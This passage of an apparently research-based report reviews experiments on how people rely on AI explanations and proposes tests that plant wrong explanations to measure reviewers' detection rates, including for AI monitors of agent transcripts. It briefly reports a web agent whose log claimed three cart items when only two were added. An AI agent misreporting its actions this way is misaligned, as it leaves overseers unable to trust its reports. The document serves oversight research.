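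This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. An invented function name will probably be on both lists, but a plausible but wrong root cause may be on neither. The estimate will therefore usually be too low, and the errors it leaves out are likely to be the most convincing.

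## Experiments on helping people oversee AI

An organisation can't list the errors its reviewers missed, but it can change what reviewers see and test whether they decide better. Researchers have recently run several experiments like this, with AI advice on facts, car prices, quiz questions and heart sounds. People who saw an AI's conclusion and its reasons tended to follow the AI more often, without getting much better at catching its mistakes. None of these experiments measured how often people notice a wrong explanation for a correct verdict, but an organisation could measure this using findings it has already confirmed.

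### Fact-checking with parts of the AI's work hidden

The most detailed test of what to show an overseer comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Paid online workers checked single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. One sentence, from an answer about green lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority label counted as the truth.

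The researchers also trained a Gemini model to check the sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers.

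People still did better where the model was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of workers 71.3%. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could nevertheless help people with these sentences. They divided workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different selections from the model's output:

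- *search results*, meaning its queries and the snippets they returned
- *evidence*, the quotations it had selected, copied word for word from web pages
- *reasoning*, its explanation of what the evidence implied for each claim
- *judgements*, its verdicts
- *confidence*, as a percentage
- *debate*, two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts

Only one selection significantly improved on the unaided group's accuracy of 67.3%. People who saw the search results and evidence, without the model's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The results look very different when split by whether the model's verdict was right:

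| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the model** | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and evidence** | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **The same, plus reasoning and judgements** | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not state the 45% figure, which is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Reasoning and judgements helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so these effects nearly cancelled out.

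Jain and colleagues define overreliance as doing significantly worse with help than without it on sentences the model got wrong. They found it when people saw the model's judgement with the evidence and reasoning, with its confidence, or with all of these, but not when people saw the judgement alone or reasoning without a judgement. But the difference between these displays is small. The estimated effect was −0.356 for judgement with confidence (p = 0.042), and as large as −0.343 among the displays that showed no significant overreliance. The study is therefore weak evidence that showing the judgement alone, or reasoning without a judgement, prevents overreliance.

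The debate display also avoided overreliance, so contrasting judgements may make people less inclined to defer to either. But it didn't help when the model was right, and overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored it.

### Practice, pay and an unmeasured case

In a later round, workers from the same pool had more practice, and showing them only the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the full output, including judgements and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% unaided to 70.0%. A display that helps new reviewers may be useless or harmful a few months later.

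Paying for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. On sentences the model had got wrong, unaided workers did better with the bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but workers who saw the model's reasoning and judgements still did much worse than unaided workers. Money had affected overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The difference may be that mazes are easier to check than facts, in which case people willing to make the effort to check a fact might still fail.

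Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the model's final judgement was right, not by whether its reasoning was. They acknowledge that this limits their measure of overreliance. Some of the right judgements probably came with wrong reasoning, and a worker who believed that reasoning would still have been scored as correct. If someone graded the reasoning shown for each sentence, the existing data could show whether wrong reasoning made workers reject right judgements. It still could not show whether workers noticed the errors, because nobody asked them.

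### Showing the two best answers

Overseers who see two candidate answers have to choose between them, which might prevent blind acceptance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, as part of a follow-up to the DeepMind study. They recruited more than 420 people online and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the AI. The 1,886 questions came from nine datasets and covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and detecting deception.

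For the questions where the AI was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions that Xu and colleagues used for testing, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

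Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind study's definition, because people did no worse on the AI's wrong answers than they had unaided. It is more accurate to say that the display passed on the AI's knowledge but did little to help people correct its errors. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If a monitor offered two possible explanations for an alert, reviewers might likewise favor the first.

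The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people those on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but not at all on the three deception datasets, which are the closest to a monitor's work. On those datasets, the AI's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The AI's confidence also did not predict which deception questions it had got wrong, so the researchers could not use it to pick out the cases that most needed a person.

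### Explanations that raised acceptance

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often people accept right advice and how often they override wrong advice. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right in 75% of cases. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the advice.

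Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). The data are compatible with either a moderate fall in overriding or a small rise. Mishra and colleagues also found no evidence that explanations increased acceptance more for correct advice than for wrong advice, and they caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

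Accuracy still improved by about 3 points, because following an adviser more often pays when the adviser is usually right. The experiment's other comparison illustrates the risk. Half of the participants saw two partial assessments alongside the overall advice, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points and lowered overriding of wrong advice by 6.1 points. With advice that is right 75% of the time, the effect on accuracy is

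0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points

If the advice were right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would reduce accuracy by 0.6 points. The models in Lu and colleagues' audit were right about vulnerabilities only slightly more than half the time.

The partial assessments affected people's decisions only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, people caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall advice. The researchers designed the study so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. Both assessments came from the same model. A reviewer might similarly place too much trust in an alert that cites both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, if one model interpreted both.

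### Explanations that cite evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, with 16 AI systems as possible partners. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The share of right answers rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, and teams seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

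When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, an AI system agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80% and cited the wording of the question. The players said they trusted the citation more, and switched to the second system's answer, which was correct.

The study didn't assign explanations at random, so the AI systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways, or may have cited them on easier questions. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish the cause. When teams revised an answer, they cited an explanation as the reason in only 4.4% of cases and agreement between the AI systems in 54.8%.

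The results of the tournament and the car experiment don't necessarily conflict. Quiz players could check a cited clue against the question and what they already knew. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations in the car experiment described how the AI had reached its advice but gave people no new evidence about the car.

Citations can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. Good reasoning and an understanding of the question were the best signs that an AI answer was right, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. A citation can also be accurate but irrelevant, like the `sprintf` call in `get_conn_text`.

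### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't anchor them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that build and test software, lists this among its conditions for effective human review and suggests tracking how often reviewers do it.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues report a randomised trial that tested the idea with 48 participants. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the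 first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

Half of the participants saw the advice before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not help, and in the last block the group that did so was less accurate, at 52% compared with 65%. That group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their own judgement declined sooner than their trust in the AI.

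The advice came without reasons, and a system that suddenly becomes wrong every time is unusual, so the trial is only indirect evidence about explanations. The quiz players also answered first and rarely let the AI mislead them, but Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Answering first may work better for people who know their subject well enough to defend their answer.

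The number of participants in the trial who reported the AI's decline also depended on what researchers asked. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline.

### From advice to a monitor's rationale

Most of these experiments compare right advice with wrong advice rather than true reasons with false ones. If reasons mainly make people more willing to accept a verdict, even false reasons would improve reviewers' scores when a monitor's verdict is right. The car and fact-checking results make this plausible, but neither study tested it.

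The working conditions also differ, because a fact-checker can search the web, while a person checking a monitor's rationale may have to search a very long transcript. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it matches the transcript.

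Studies of people who supervise AI agents are closer to this situation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using a web-browsing agent. One participant asked it to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. This is a single case, but it directly shows someone failing to notice a false account of what an agent had done.

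Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The 36 people who supervised a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. The 71 participants in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) frequently accepted an AI detector's assessments with little change.

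Showing evidence without a conclusion seems the best of the displays tested so far to try with monitors. The reviewer would see the flagged passages, describe what the agent did, and only then read the monitor's rationale. VERA's structured records and SAFE's code-linked explanations also give readers specific claims to check. Software could confirm that every quoted passage appears in the transcript, as DeepMind's did for web quotations, but the monitor might still have selected the wrong passages. Reviewers would also need enough time. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found an agent's displayed reasoning useful only when they could keep up with it.

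### Planting wrong explanations

An organisation could measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by attaching wrong explanations to findings it already understands. Planting known errors is not a new idea. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch, and Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests the same for any company that relies on human approval of AI output. The difference here is that the verdict stays right and only the explanation is wrong. The test could run as follows:

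1. **Collect confirmed findings.** For a code flaw, this means a reproducer that triggers it and a fix that stops it. For an AI monitor, it means a closed case in which investigators established what the agent did and, as far as possible, why.
2. **Swap explanations.** Give a finding the explanation that belongs to another one, and change the names of variables and functions so that it reads naturally. Someone who knows the case must confirm that the new explanation is wrong for it.
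3. **Add controls.** Include findings with correct explanations, edited just as heavily, and some false alarms.
4. **Divide the findings among reviewers.** Each finding should appear with its correct explanation for some reviewers and with a swapped one for others, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.
5. **Record the response.** Note whether the reviewer acts on the finding, what cause they state in their own words, any objection they raise and the fix they propose.
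6. **Correct the record.** Restore the right explanation and check every fix before anyone deploys it.

For example, a tester could pair `get_conn_text` with an explanation written for another function in which `sprintf` really does overflow a buffer. This would resemble the mistake Claude Sonnet 4.5 made on its own.

The controls are essential because a reviewer who objects to every explanation would catch all the wrong ones. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, for instance, rejected many correct assertions along with the wrong ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer found 71. Litvak did not count false positives, so the test can't distinguish careful reviewers from those that complain a lot. The false alarms are also needed because, without them, reviewers would soon learn that every finding is real and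 stop thinking about the verdict.

The order of the questions matters as well. Reviewers should state the cause and propose a fix before anyone asks them about the explanation. A direct question can come last, with its results reported separately, since it tripled the share who reported a problem in the heart-sound trial. The answers then have to be read together:

| Stated cause | Objection | Proposed fix | Likely meaning |
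|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted cause** | None | Repairs the wrong code | Believed the explanation |
| **Real cause** | Yes | Repairs the right code | Noticed the error |
| **Real cause** | None | Repairs the right code | Found the cause, but may have ignored the explanation |
| **None or vague** | Yes | None, finding dismissed | Noticed the error but lost the defect |
| **None or vague** | None | Deletes the function | Unclear |

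The third row needs a counting rule before the test begins. A strict count would include only reviewers who object to the tool's explanation, while a broader one would also include those who state the real cause without objecting. Reporting both would show how many reviewers work from the code and ignore the tool's reasons.

Deleting the planted text is not enough to correct the record, because a reviewer may have copied the false cause into a ticket, told a colleague about it or written a patch that leaves the flaw open. Reviewers should also learn the real cause of each finding once the test is over, since participants in a study by Spitzer and colleagues described architectural styles less well after reading wrong explanations. Tests of AI monitors should use closed cases inserted into the queue, never live alerts, because a planted explanation could delay the response to real harm. A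 coordinator outside the review team must know which cases were inserted and stop any action on them.

### Calculating the detection rate

Suppose reviewers notice 18 of 60 planted explanations. The detection rate is 18/60, or 30%, but a sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it for proportions. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of planted explanations and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

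[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 60, this becomes (0.332 ± 0.120) ÷ 1.064, or about 20% to 43%. The organisation could conclude that its reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they catch one in five or two in five. Narrowing the range to about 25% to 36% would take 240 planted explanations.

The formula treats the 60 results as independent, but they are not if six reviewers each judged ten explanations. One careful person could account for most of the 18. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to only 60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 32 independent results, and the range widens to roughly 17% to 47%. It is therefore better to use more reviewers and give each one fewer planted explanations.

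The controls need the same calculation. If reviewers also object to 15 of 60 correct explanations (25%), a detection rate of 30% is little evidence that they can tell wrong explanations from right ones.

The result applies only to errors like those in the test. An explanation taken from an unrelated file is easier to reject than one about a neighbouring line, so testers should report these separately. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same doubt applies to this test. All seven errors that no AI reviewer found were omissions. Swapping explanations produces mostly false statements, so a fuller test would also include true explanations with an essential step removed. The most realistic test would use wrong explanations that the tool produced and someone later caught, although this would exclude errors that nobody has caught.

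### Cost and reviewers who expect a test

These tests mainly require expert time. If preparing a swapped explanation takes an hour and reviewing a finding takes half an hour, a test with 60 swapped explanations, 60 correct ones and 30 false alarms would take 60 + 75 = 135 hours. A test four times as large would take 540 hours. Teams that review few cases would also wait longer for results. If people review 50 flagged transcripts a week and one in ten is a planted test case, collecting 60 results takes 12 weeks, and the company may have replaced the monitor by then.

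Reviewers may also learn to expect planted errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, tests how expectations affect checking. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial figures after the researchers told it how often the drafts contained errors. In almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where checking became worthwhile. The researchers stress that this is not direct evidence about people, but the cost account of overreliance predicts a similar, if less abrupt, change in them.

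If reviewers believe that a third of explanations have been deliberately made wrong, they will probably check far more than usual, and the measured detection rate will overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. Some organisations may want the extra checking, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit. But an organisation that plants faults often enough to keep reviewers alert can't use the results to measure how alert they would be otherwise.

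To measure how reviewers normally behave, an organisation could tell them that occasional tests take place, without saying when, and keep planted explanations rare. It could then compare the first few weeks with later ones to see whether reviewers catch more of the planted explanations as they hear about them from each other. It should also watch for reviewers who dismiss a real finding because its explanation is odd and they assume it is a test. With an AI monitor, they could end up ignoring a real alarm, so they would need a standing rule to treat every case as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise.
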